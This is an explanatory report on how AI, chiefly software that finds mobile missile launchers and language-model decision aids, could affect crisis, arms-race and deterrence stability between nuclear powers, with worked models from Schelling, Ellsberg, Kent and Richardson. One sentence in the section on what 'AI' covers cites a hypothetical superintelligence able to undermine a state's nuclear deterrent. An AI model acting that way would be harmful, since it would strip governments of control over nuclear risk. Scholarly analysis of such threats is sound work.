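# Crisis, arms-race and deterrence stability in assessments of AI in nuclear forces

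## What "stability" means when people discuss nuclear weapons

In the narrow sense, strategic stability means that neither of two nuclear-armed rivals has a reason to strike first or to build up its arsenal. More loosely, the term means little more than peace between them. Strategists have argued in these terms since about 1960, and they now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes nuclear forces more or less stable. The question is hard to answer as it stands because "stable" can mean at least three things, and the same software can affect each of them differently.

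Some states carry nuclear missiles on trucks and move them around so that an enemy does not know where to aim. Acton (2013) noted in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that every state with nuclear weapons had road-mobile ballistic missiles, submarines that carry ballistic missiles, or both, even though such missiles are generally less accurate and carry less. States accepted these drawbacks because the missiles were hard to find. Suppose an enemy trains software on satellite images until it can tell a missile launcher from an ordinary truck, then runs it on every new image.

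Crisis stability depends on whether either side is tempted to strike first. A side with software that finds mobile missile launchers may come to think that it could destroy them before they fire, and the side with the launchers may want to fire them while it still has them. Arms-race stability depends on whether either side is driven to build more weapons. The owner of the launchers might buy more trucks or submarines over several years, even with no crisis in sight. Deterrence stability depends on whether the threat of retaliation stays strong. The software may not weaken that threat, however good it is, if enough launchers would survive an attack. A technology can affect one kind of stability without affecting another. Software that finds a quarter of the launchers could set off an expensive building programme without giving any sane leader a reason to attack.

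### The nuclear terms, and what "AI" covers

A state has a *second-strike capability* if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. This depends on which forces would survive, so a thousand missiles in a field might provide less of a second strike than ten on a submarine that nobody can find. When both rivals have this capability, strategists call the situation mutual vulnerability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) places mutual vulnerability at the centre of the idea of stability, on the reasoning that retaliation would do so much damage that starting a nuclear war, or even risking one, would never make sense.

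*Counterforce* means attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command, as opposed to its cities. The usual aim is *damage limitation*, which means reducing the harm an opponent can do by destroying its weapons before they are launched. A state's vulnerability to such attacks depends heavily on where it keeps its warheads. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, cites American estimates for 1980 that put 75 percent of Soviet strategic warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles and 20 percent on submarines. For the United States the figures were 24 percent and 50 percent. Most Soviet land-based missiles were in fixed silos, so accurate American warheads threatened a much larger share of the Soviet force than equally accurate Soviet warheads would have threatened of the American force.

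*Pre-emption* is striking first because the opponent's attack seems imminent. No state has ever used nuclear weapons for this reason, but both superpowers planned to. According to Acton, Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied exclusively on pre-emption, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington meant to do the same, and early American plans also relied on it heavily. *Launch on warning* is launching after sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads arrive. The state's missiles then don't have to survive the attack, but launching on a false alarm would start the war. The Soviet Union developed this option from the early 1970s, along with plans for delayed retaliation.

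All of these depend on *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state controls its nuclear weapons. NC3 has to deliver genuine launch orders and prevent any other launch. Missiles that survive an attack can't be used to retaliate if no order can reach them. Anna Miskelley, in American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, describes a second strike as one that a state directs through whatever NC3 survives. An enemy could therefore threaten a state's ability to retaliate by attacking its NC3 instead of its missiles.

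"AI" in this debate mostly means machine learning for specific tasks, such as software that learns from many examples to recognise a launcher in an image or a missile's track in radar data. It also means large language models, the technology behind chatbots, used to summarise reports and suggest options in a crisis. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review* warns that AI that sifts data from many sensors, together with precise conventional weapons, may put mobile nuclear forces at risk, and that decision aids may "hallucinate", or produce false statements that seem plausible. It also allows that machine learning could help leaders distinguish real signals from noise. Software that finds mobile launchers is enough to raise the problem of stability, but some authors go much further. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a hypothetical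 superintelligence able to undermine a nuclear power's deterrent outright.

### Where the idea of stability came from

The term "stability" entered nuclear strategy through concern about surprise attack. In the 1950s American planners feared that Soviet bombs would destroy their bombers on the ground. To protect them, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, was keeping up to a third of them on fifteen-minute alert by late 1957. But crews ready to take off at the first warning might do so on a false alarm. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, imagined two fleets of bombers sighting each other over the Arctic and each concluding that the war had begun.

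That spring Thomas Schelling, an American economist on sabbatical in London, was writing a paper on the same predicament for the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the US Air Force. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two adversaries' fears of each other could compound until one of them attacked. His answer depended on the difference between an equilibrium and a stable equilibrium. In *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, Wilson (2019) explains this difference with a pencil standing on its end and a curved dish resting on its rounded side. Both are in equilibrium, but only the dish is stable, because it comes back to rest after a nudge that would knock the pencil over.

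Wilson argues that Schelling took this idea from macroeconomics, although historians and strategists have usually credited it to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the 1940s Schelling had trained among followers of John Maynard Keynes, who modelled a national economy as a few large quantities, such as income and spending, that keep adjusting to one another. Their central device was the "multiplier", the total spending that results from one extra dollar of spending. If every extra dollar leads to another 50 cents of spending, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2 dollars. The model settles whenever each dollar leads to less than one further dollar. Otherwise the sum has no limit and the model never settles. Economists could also check this on a graph by drawing a curve for each quantity and seeing which one cut the other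 from below. Schelling published a graph of this kind in 1947. In 1958 he replaced income and spending with the probabilities of two states attacking by mistake and applied the same test.

The case that Schelling's idea of nuclear stability came from his economics rests on method and wording. In 1946 he described an economic model without a finite multiplier as "explosive"; his nuclear paper describes a "multiplier" system that is "stable or explosive" depending on the numbers. He borrowed one assumption from an old model of two competing sellers, in which each treats the other's output as fixed. But one of his own teachers had called that model thoroughly unstable, so it was an unlikely source for a theory of stability. Schelling never acknowledged a link between his economics and his strategy, either in print or when he corresponded with Wilson late in his life. The match is too close to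 be chance, but it doesn't establish what he had in mind.

The 1958 paper's omission of the secure second strike mattered more for later debates. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, had argued for years that the United States should disperse and protect its bombers, but he began to describe this as a way to a "stable" balance only after Schelling's paper had circulated at RAND. By December 1958 Schelling was making the same connection, calling the situation stable when neither side could, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. Most people who use the word today mean this. In 1956, however, the physicist C. W. Sherwin had used "truly stable" to describe a situation in which one's own cities and forces were safe and the adversary's were not, which is close to the opposite.

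Gavin thinks the early strategists also misread history. They saw Pearl Harbor as an attack that came without warning, though American leaders had known for months that their demands on Japan made war likely. They also thought mobilisation timetables had forced governments into the First World War, a view most historians have since given up. If wars come from politics, the technical features of weapons may matter less than the theory of stability implies. Acton had already granted most of this kind of criticism, including that politics causes wars. He defended the theory as a smaller claim, that once a crisis has made nuclear use a real possibility, it is better if nobody feels pressed to go first.

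### Three senses of "strategic stability"

Acton sets out three broad ways people use the term "strategic stability", as observed by Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START arms treaty talks. The narrowest meaning is that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. A broader meaning is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. The broadest is a regional or global environment in which states have peaceful relations.

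The same situation can be stable by one of these definitions and unstable by another. Imagine two nuclear-armed neighbours fighting over a border with tanks and artillery, while each keeps submarines at sea that the other cannot find. Neither gains by using nuclear weapons first, so their relationship is stable in the narrow sense even though they are at war. Definitions of the narrow sense also differ. A state that is losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to frighten the winner into stopping. Under Warner's wording, that is a failure of crisis stability because it is a first use. Acton would exclude it and count only cases where a state goes first because it fears that the other side is about to. His version is more useful for judging AI because it isolates one route to nuclear war, and the remedies for fear of attack (forces that are harder to destroy, better warning, better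 communication) differ from the remedies for losing a conventional war.

Governments seldom define "stability". The nearest thing to an official definition dates from June 1990, when the United States and the Soviet Union were completing START, the first treaty to make major cuts in both their strategic warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms*, they agreed that their next talks would emphasise "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike", putting fewer warheads on each delivery vehicle, and giving priority to systems that could survive an attack. The number of warheads on each missile matters because an attacker can use one or two warheads to destroy a missile carrying ten. That makes the missile a tempting target and gives its owner a strong reason to fire it early.

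The 1990 statement does not explicitly define strategic stability, so readers have had to infer a definition from its aims. Arbatov (2022) finds one in the wording on first-strike incentives. McDowell (2025), in *Stability by Any Other Name*, calls the statement the first use of the term on which both superpowers agreed, and connects it with first-strike stability, the part of crisis stability that depends on the forces themselves. Katzke and Futerman describe it as still the only formal agreement on strategic stability, which is true between Washington and Moscow, but China and Russia have issued three joint statements of their own, in 2016, 2019 and 2025. Yamaguchi's (2025) commentary on the latest of these shows that the two countries mean something broader and more political by the term. Even in 1990 the superpowers may have agreed less than they appeared to, since Cameron argues that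 they wanted different things from the concept throughout the START talks.

### One division among several, and two imaginary states

This report divides stability into crisis, arms-race and deterrence stability, but other authors divide it differently. Acton treats crisis and arms-race instability as one phenomenon on different timescales, because the same fear of a first strike can lead a state to fire within minutes or to build up its forces for years. He suggests "deterrence stability" as a less grandiose name for the whole. The roundtable's *Introduction*, following Gavin, separates a vertical component (rivals who deter each other) from a horizontal one (the spread of new military technology to more states). This report uses "deterrence stability" more narrowly, to mean that the threat of retaliation stays credible despite changes in technology or forces. It treats this separately because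 some uses of AI, especially automated retaliation, mainly concern whether a state could carry out its threat.

An example with invented numbers helps distinguish the three kinds of stability. State B has 100 nuclear missiles with one warhead each, 60 in silos at known locations and 40 on trucks. Its rival, state A, has 200 warheads and would aim two at every target it could locate. Assume that two warheads always destroy their target, and that 20 warheads landing on A would do more damage than its leaders could accept for any gain.

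At the start, A can locate only 4 of the trucks at any moment. A first strike would destroy the 60 silos and those 4 trucks, leaving B with 36 missiles, well over the 20 it needs. Then A acquires software that locates 30 trucks. A first strike would now leave B with 10 missiles.

In a crisis, B's leaders might launch as soon as they believed an attack was coming, while they still had all 100 missiles, and A's leaders, guessing this, might try to strike first. Over a longer period, B could buy another 40 trucks. If the software still found three in four, 20 of the 80 would stay hidden and B would regain its second strike. But A would then have 120 located targets and need 240 warheads to cover them, 40 more than it owns, so A would have a reason to build as well. Whether B's threat of retaliation has failed in the meantime depends on the assumption that it takes 20 warheads to deter A's leaders.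 If 5 would be enough, the 10 surviving missiles still deter them.

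## Crisis stability: when fear of attack becomes a reason to attack

Acton counts first use as a failure of crisis stability only when it is driven by fear that the other side will use nuclear weapons first. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, defined crisis stability differently in 1985, as the degree to which the characteristics of strategic forces reduce incentives to start using nuclear weapons in a crisis. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, also quote the OTA's test for weapons, which classes a weapon as destabilising if it adds significantly to the incentives to attack, and particularly to attack quickly, before leaders can gather reliable information.

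*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) discusses similar ideas under the broader term "strategic stability". When strategic stability holds, two sides that wish to avoid war feel no pressure to pre-empt, even in the middle of a crisis. War then happens only if at least one side deliberately chooses it, believing that a challenge to its core interests leaves no other recourse.

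### Three cases that separate the definitions

Suppose state A sees state B driving missiles out of their garrisons, concludes that B will launch within the hour, and strikes. If B was only trying to protect its missiles, Acton and Horowitz would both call this a failure of stability. The OTA would too, provided that A's or B's forces gave A something to gain by going first. If B really was about to attack, Acton would still call the crisis unstable because fear drove A's decision, but the case would no longer meet Horowitz's condition that both sides wish to avoid war.

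Suppose that B is losing a conventional war and fires one nuclear missile at an airbase to frighten A into a ceasefire. Acton excludes this case. Horowitz's definition also excludes it, but on different grounds, because B escalated deliberately to protect its core interests. The OTA's wording covers any incentive to start using nuclear weapons, so it would include B's strike if the design of B's forces made the strike more tempting. A stock of small warheads built for such strikes might have that effect.

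Fear can also lead to a limited strike. Acton thinks that a state expecting a nuclear attack is much more likely to fire a few weapons as a warning than to attempt a huge strike on the enemy's arsenal. He notes that only Russia has anything approaching the means for a huge strike against the United States. So B might fire the same missile at the same airbase for either reason, and an outside observer might never learn which. Acton accepts this drawback of defining stability by motive because policies that reduce one motive can strengthen the other. Some American strategists want to be able to destroy a weaker adversary's whole nuclear force, so that its leader would not dare to fire that single missile. They admit that this would also give the leader more reason to fear a first strike. A definition that combines the two motives makes this trade-off harder to see. The phrase "crisis instability"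 encourages people to combine them, even though there is more than one type of incentive to strike first, as Glasser noted in *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990*.

The last case is a launch on a false alarm, which Horowitz thinks could easily have happened in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that did not exist. By his definition, such a war would be a failure of stability because nobody wanted it. Under the OTA's definition, the fault lies with forces that leave leaders no time to check the warning. Acton's definition fits a little awkwardly, because leaders who launch on a false report believe that the enemy has already attacked, not that it is about to. Still, they act out of fear of a nuclear attack, and though they think they are retaliating, they are the first to use nuclear weapons. If a faulty circuit launched a missile without anyone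 believing an attack was under way, fear would play no part, and only Horowitz's definition would clearly apply.

### Schelling's householder and burglar

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) pictures a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on without end. If shooting first helps, every layer of suspicion seems to add a reason to shoot. Two nuclear powers are in the same position when a surprise attack offers some advantage, even if both would much prefer no war. Schelling had asked in 1958 whether two rational players who fully understood their predicament could end up in this position.

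Schelling began by giving each layer of suspicion its own probability. P₁ is the chance that the other side would attack even if it had nothing to fear, P₂ is the chance that it thinks we would, P₃ is the chance that it thinks we think it would, and so on. The overall chance that it attacks is then 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…, with one factor for each layer. Three layers at 0.1 each give 0.27, and adding more layers moves the figure towards 1. Schelling dropped this version because each probability is assumed separately rather than derived from the other layers, so the model assumes the build-up of suspicion that he wanted to explain.

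In the next version, each side has a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, perhaps through irrationality or because somebody launches by mistake. Both sides know both figures. Schelling then put a value on each outcome for either player, with peace worth 1:

| | The other side holds back | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **We attack** | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the other side attacks in error. Holding back is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7, and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, so a rational player holds back. The two options become equal when the chance of error reaches 0.5. (A player's own chance of error changes these values somewhat but not which option is better.)

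In this model, fear of the other side's fear either leaves the risk exactly where it began or makes attack certain. If each player's chance of error is 0.2, neither has enough reason to attack. Each can work out that the other has reached the same conclusion, so there is no additional fear to consider. If one player's chance of error is 0.6, the other attacks to forestall it, and the error-prone player, foreseeing this, attacks as well. Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn, with each turn representing one more cycle of suspicion.

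This depends on Schelling's assumption that two players who both see that mutual restraint is best will trust each other to choose it. He thought the assumption questionable when restraint is only slightly better than a surprise attack. Trust is needed because, in the table, a player who is sure that the other will attack does better by attacking too (0 rather than −0.5). Mutual attack is therefore as self-consistent as mutual restraint, and rational players can end up there if they lose confidence in each other.

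In the model, a state can also benefit from limiting its own capacity for surprise. When the other side's chance of error is 0.6, attacking is worth 0.2 and holding back is worth 0.1, so the state attacks. The other side anticipates this, and both end up with 0. If the state could not achieve surprise, attacking would be worth 0, so it would hold back and both would be better off. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Similarly, a state might benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning of attack.

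To get the spiral he had started with, Schelling had to let fear change how likely a side was to attack, rather than what it decided. Nervousness has this effect. The householder trembles, the burglar notices and trembles too, and the chance of a shot rises each time they look at each other. A vote can have the same effect if a frightening report sways some members of a war cabinet and the majority depends on who happens to be in the room.

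His most important case concerns warning systems and doesn't depend on anyone being nervous. A warning system can miss a real attack, or it can mistake a seagull for a bomber and cause an accidental attack. On a fixed budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A state that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly choose a more sensitive setting and accept more false alarms. That makes it more likely to attack by accident, so its rival has reason to make its own system more sensitive too.

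Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts, as with the multiplier Schelling knew from economics. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose A's chance of attacking by accident rises by 4 percentage points, and each state responds to any rise in the other's chance with a rise half as large in its own. B's chance goes up by 2 points, A's by 1 more, B's by another half, and the process dies away with A's chance up by about 5.3 points in all. If each state responded with a rise 1.2 times as large, every rise would be bigger than the last. The process settles only if the two states' multiples, multiplied together, come to less than 1.

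A state won't always react this way. If its rival's warning has also become more reliable, an accidental attack is less likely to achieve surprise and so turns out worse for the attacker, which is a reason for caution. By Schelling's arithmetic, two identical states that had to have identical warning systems would do best to agree on having none, because then neither could launch on a false alarm. This holds only while neither would choose to attack an opponent that had no warning. Each state acting alone still wants its warning system, which makes both less safe.

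### The critical probability

How sure would leaders have to be that an attack was coming before striking first looked better than waiting? Let p be their estimate of the chance that the other side will attack. Let S be the cost of going second, after absorbing the enemy's attack, and F the cost of going first and suffering the retaliation. If there is no attack, waiting costs nothing, so its expected cost is p × S. A first strike costs F for certain. Striking looks better when

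p × S > F, that is, when p > F/S.

The ratio F/S is the *critical probability*. In the running example, A and B have the same invented losses, F = 80 and S = 100, with no nuclear war counting as 0, so the critical probability is 0.8 for each state. Leaders who put the chance of attack at 0.5 expect a loss of 50 from waiting and 80 from striking, so they wait. At 0.9, the expected loss from waiting rises to 90, and striking looks better.

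Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, derived this threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and called it the "critical risk". Glenn Kent, a US Air Force general who later worked at RAND, arrived at the same comparison because he distrusted the usual account of deterrence. In his 2008 memoir, published by RAND, Kent recalls that analysts compared Soviet losses from striking first with losses in peace, which were zero, and so concluded that striking first made no sense. He thought that in a crisis, Soviet and American leaders would instead compare their losses from striking first with their losses from waiting and perhaps striking second.

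Ellsberg used the threshold to show that more weapons could make a state less safe. His example was a proposal to put unprotected medium-range missiles at fixed sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy most of them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to American retaliation and the Soviet F would hardly change. But if the United States struck first, the missiles would do great damage, so the Soviet S would rise sharply. F/S would fall, and Moscow would need less evidence of an American attack before striking. Its estimate of p might also rise, because Washington would have more to gain from going first. Missiles on submarines, by contrast, are hard to destroy, so an attacker suffers nearly as much by going first as by going second, and F/S approaches 1.

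A low threshold matters because warning systems regularly produce ambiguous signs of attack. With a threshold of 0.8, leaders need to be nearly certain that an attack is coming before they strike first. If A acquired software that located most of B's mobile launchers, and this cut A's cost of going first from 80 to 30, A's threshold would drop to 0.3, and a worrying radar track might be enough to prompt a strike. Even if B's threshold stayed the same, B's leaders would know that A's had fallen and would have reason to raise their estimate of p.

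Ellsberg also thought the margin between the two options mattered. At p = 0.1, A's expected loss is 10 from waiting and 80 from striking. At p = 0.7, the figures are 70 and 80. Leaders prefer to wait in both cases, but when the margin is small, a modest piece of bad news could lead them to strike, and they have less reason to work to prevent accidents and unauthorised launches.

The simple formula assumes that a state loses nothing if there is no nuclear war, although Ellsberg pointed out that it might face defeat in a limited war or uprisings at home. If a state loses N even without a nuclear war, the expected loss from waiting is (1 − p) × N + p × S, and the threshold becomes (F − N)/(S − N). Suppose that B is losing a conventional war and puts that loss at 60. Its threshold falls from 0.8 to 20/40, or 0.5, although neither side's nuclear forces have changed. If the loss reaches 80, the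 threshold is zero and B would strike even without fearing a nuclear attack. The formula therefore includes both of Acton's motives, and fear matters less as the loss from holding back approaches the loss from striking.

Ellsberg's formula also assumes that a first strike has the same payoff whether or not the enemy was about to attack. In Schelling's table, an attack that meets another attack is worth less than one that achieves complete surprise, and the threshold for striking is one half. Ellsberg's formula gives one third when applied to the same table without that distinction, which is too low.

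Leaders also have more than two options, and they don't have to choose at a single moment. They can wait ten more minutes for a second sensor, telephone the other side, move their missiles or fire a few weapons as a warning. A state that can launch on warning may lose less by going second, since it can fire before its missiles are hit. Nobody can measure p, so a leader with a critical probability of 0.8 could not reliably tell a chance of 0.7 from one of 0.9. Ellsberg described his framework as, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions".

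### The Kent–Thaler index

Kent wanted a number that would let officials compare one set of forces with another. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) judged forces by their first-strike stability, which they said requires that neither superpower think the other has a motive to strike first. Kent did not think anyone could quantify the other components of crisis stability, such as stress and misreading the enemy's intentions.

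To build the index, he and Thaler first modeled an attacker who strikes the targets that offer the best return, starting with submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in silos, and finally submarine patrol areas. At each stage the attacker uses up some weapons and destroys some of the enemy's. The weapons each side has left determine how much damage it can do to what the other values, which for Kent meant population, war industry, the forces for fighting abroad and the national leadership. Each additional weapon adds less damage, because the best targets are hit first. Kent estimated that 2,000 weapons would destroy 80 percent of what the United States valued but only about 55 percent of what the Soviet Union valued, because American assets were more concentrated.

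Kent then turned damage into cost:

cost = damage to oneself + λ × (1 − damage to the enemy).

Damage runs from 0 to 1. The weight λ (lambda) reflects how much a state minds leaving its enemy intact. Kent set it at 0.3 because states care more about limiting their own losses than about damaging the enemy. The cost also equals damage to oneself, minus λ times damage to the enemy, plus λ. The added λ keeps the cost from falling below zero, so a nuclear war can't count as a gain. If both sides suffer 70 percent damage, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79.

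The last stage divides each side's cost of going first by its cost of going second, then multiplies the two ratios together:

index = (C₁/C₂ for one side) × (C₁/C₂ for the other side),

where C₁ is the cost of going first and C₂ the cost of going second. If neither side can reduce its losses by striking first, both ratios are 1 and so is the index, which is as stable as forces can be. If either side could strike first at no cost, the index would be 0.

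Each ratio is a critical probability. In the simple model C₁ is F and C₂ is S, so the index for A and B is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. To apply Kent's weight of 0.3, suppose that 80 and 100 are percentages of damage, and that whichever state goes first suffers 80 and inflicts 100. C₁ is then 0.80 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.80, and C₂ is 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 1.06. Each ratio is about 0.75, and the index is 0.57. The index falls slightly because a state that goes second also does less harm to its enemy.

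Kent sensibly used the index to rank alternative forces rather than to measure absolute safety. An index of 0.64 could describe two states with thresholds of 0.8, or one state with a threshold of 0.64 facing another that has nothing to gain from striking first. The index also includes no estimate of p, so two calm states with an index of 0.64 may be much less likely to fight than two frightened states with an index of 0.9.

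The method produced some useful comparisons of forces. Kent found that neither superpower stood to gain much by striking first in the late 1980s, and that cutting their arsenals would not necessarily improve stability. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990), Kent and Thaler extended the method to nationwide missile defences and concluded that deploying them would generally erode first-strike stability. In the running example, defences that can stop 10 missiles would make little difference to A against all 100 of B's. But if A first destroyed all but 10, the same defences could stop the entire retaliation, which makes a first strike more attractive.

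*First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* (Best and Bracken, 1995) extended the calculation beyond two states. Its measure covers the incentives of all the major nuclear countries, in every possible coalition, to refrain from a pre-emptive attack. With more than two arsenals, a state that uses its weapons against one rival has to consider the weapons the others still have.

Another of Kent's results shows how the index can mislead. He recommended that leaders regard putting forces on alert early in a crisis as stabilising, contrary to popular belief. Submarines at sea and missiles away from their garrisons are harder to destroy, so an alert leaves the enemy worse off if it strikes first and one's own side better off if it strikes second. Acton agrees that an alert can make forces more survivable. But it can also signal an intention to escalate, and dispersing missiles makes an accidental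 or unauthorised launch more likely, especially if field commanders are given authority to fire. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and dispersed aircraft from them after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. The index would reflect the bombers' improved survivability but not how Moscow might have interpreted their dispersal.

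### Desperate leaders and stable forces

In the RAND study *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) argued that analysts usually overemphasized the vulnerability of forces. He wrote short stories in which a national leader plausibly orders a first strike, compared them with research on known errors of human reasoning, and sorted the paths that led to the decision. Most involved desperation and fatalism, with little calculation. A leader might conclude that total war was inevitable, or that striking first offered the only chance of survival, however small.

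Beliefs like these affect the parts of the formula that cannot be derived from counting weapons. A leader convinced that war is inevitable and imminent has set p close to 1, and will favor striking if the critical probability is any lower than that. Estimates of the costs can shift as well. Davis expected leaders in a crisis to judge an option they disliked by its worst case and one they were clinging to by its best case. A leader drawn to striking would therefore overestimate S, underestimate F, and arrive at a lower threshold than an analyst assessing the same forces in peacetime.

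Davis was somewhat optimistic because political leaders are seldom overawed by technical calculations and many seek a range of advice. He also thought leaders should be told repeatedly that striking first could not save their country, because retaliation would destroy it anyway. In the formula, this means that F is nearly as large as S. This argument is still about forces, and it could steady a frightened leader only if it were true.

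Acton agrees that emotion, pressure, bad advice and poor communication all affect whether a leader pre-empts, and that Cold War analysts neglected them partly because they were hard to quantify. He therefore calls first-strike stability necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability. But he disagrees with critics who reject the whole idea because some models of it are crude, which he compares to rejecting nuclear deterrence out of distaste for game theory. His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that survivable forces don't matter. It does not help an official decide how to divide spending between hardening silos and training leaders to make decisions under stress, which was closer to Davis's concern.

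According to the usual argument, a state might pre-empt even though it expected terrible retaliation, because a first strike can look like the least bad option if war seems likely enough. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied formal games that are completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage, and identified four general conditions that ensure this stability. He concluded that stability results from several factors acting together, and that strategists had concentrated too narrowly on the advantage of striking first.

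The example of A and B shows more simply how such an advantage can exist without leading to an attack. If nuclear war were certain, each would save 20 by going first. But if each can see that the other would attack only out of fear, and neither has any other reason to attack, both can keep their estimates of p close to zero, far below 0.8. Their peace is less secure than in Powell's games, since it would not survive a loss of confidence. So crisis stability does not require first-strike stability if the latter means that nobody gains anything by going first. Acton's claim is more convincing if first-strike stability is a matter of degree, as in Kent's index, and crisis stability requires only that the advantage be too small to matter at the levels of fear a crisis is likely to produce.

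## Arms-race stability: when one side's forces make the other build more

Even when the advantage of striking first is too small to start a war, it can lead a state to buy more missiles. Writing about missile defences in 1985, the Office of Technology Assessment considered a deployment destabilising to the arms competition if the other side was likely to respond with a deployment of its own, and if that response was likely to lead the first side to deploy still more. Acton defines stability by motive instead. He calls an arms race stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to enlarge or improve its nuclear force out of fear that the other would gain a meaningful advantage by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

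Suppose B buys 40 missiles to impress its neighbours, A buys 40 because its politicians refuse to fall behind, and B then buys 40 more. This meets the OTA's test for an unstable race, but Acton would not count it because nobody feared a first strike. Now suppose A acquires software that locates most of B's missile trucks, B buys 40 more trucks to protect its ability to retaliate, and A does nothing further. Acton would call this unstable as soon as B had a reason to buy the trucks. It would not meet the OTA's test, because A's software provoked only one response.

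The OTA's test is easier to apply, since an official can often guess what a rival will buy without knowing why. Acton's is more useful for choosing a remedy. In the second case, B might stop buying if A gave it some assurance that B's trucks were safe, but it would make no difference to a state that wanted missiles for prestige.

The OTA thought an unstable arms race could sometimes benefit the state that started it. Two states competing to build defences might both end up well protected and stop. A state with better technology might win at a price it could afford, or force its rival to take money away from conventional forces. David Yost's *Strategic stability in the Cold War* (2011) describes American efforts of this kind, which exploited the Soviet habit of spending heavily on air defence so that less money would be left for offensive missiles. But a race can also cost billions and leave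 both states where they began, or with weapons that make a crisis more dangerous.

### Richardson's equations

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race is older than nuclear weapons. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the two that became famous, where x is the level of A's arms and y the level of B's:

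dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", meaning how much a state's existing weapons slow its buying of more. The last terms, g and h, are "grievance", which leads a state to arm even if its rival has no weapons.

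The arsenals stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens at

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

The race settles at these levels only if ab > kl, so that fatigue outweighs reaction. The ratio k/a is the number of weapons A eventually adds for each extra weapon B holds, and l/b is the number B eventually adds for each extra weapon A holds. The condition is therefore that the product of these two ratios is less than 1. Schelling applied the same test to warning systems.

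In the running example, arms are in warheads and time is in years. The values are invented: a and b are 0.4, k and l are 0.2, g is 60 and h is 0. Then ab is 0.16 and kl is 0.04, and the race settles with A at 200 warheads and B at 100. B has no grievance, so its whole arsenal is a reaction to A's. If A's new software makes B react twice as strongly, l rises to 0.4. B starts adding warheads at a rate of 40 a year, and A responds. The race still settles, but with 300 warheads on each side. If l reached 0.8, kl would equal ab and the arsenals would grow without limit.

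A race can therefore be stable in Richardson's sense even though B's arsenal triples. Smith cautions that this is not the same as strategic stability. The equations still help explain why the OTA looked for a second response as well as a first. If A ignored B's arsenal, k would be zero and the race would settle however strongly B reacted.

A race that ought to settle may not if the states react slowly. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, put a time lag into both equations to represent the time taken by intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory construction. If the lag is too long, the arsenals overshoot and then swing more and more widely. By their formula, the longest safe lag in the example is about 2.6 years before A acquires the software and 2.3 years afterwards, and building missiles can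 easily take longer. But their model also delays each state's reaction to the burden of its own weapons. If only the reaction to the rival were delayed, ab > kl would still be enough for the race to settle.

Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. That spending grew roughly exponentially, as the model predicts for an unstable race. According to Smith, the same growth could have come from arms industries within each country, or from both sides reacting to a third party. Later studies found little evidence of stable equations linking the military spending of rival states. Such equations fit India and Pakistan better than most rivals from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear.

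### How many weapons B needs

A nuclear state that does stop to think may care less about matching its rival's total than about how many of its own weapons would survive an attack. Suppose B's planners want 50 warheads to survive, instead of the 20 assumed earlier, to allow for missiles that fail. If half of B's force would survive, it needs 100. In general,

warheads needed = survivors wanted ÷ share that survives.

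If A's software cuts the share of B's warheads that would survive an attack to a quarter, B needs 200 warheads to have 50 left. The same drop in the share requires more new warheads when fewer would survive to begin with. If the share falls from 50 to 40 percent, B needs 25 more warheads, but if it falls from 20 to 10 percent, B needs 250 more. Missile defences also raise the number. If half of B's warheads would survive but A could intercept half of those, B would again need 200 for 50 to get through.

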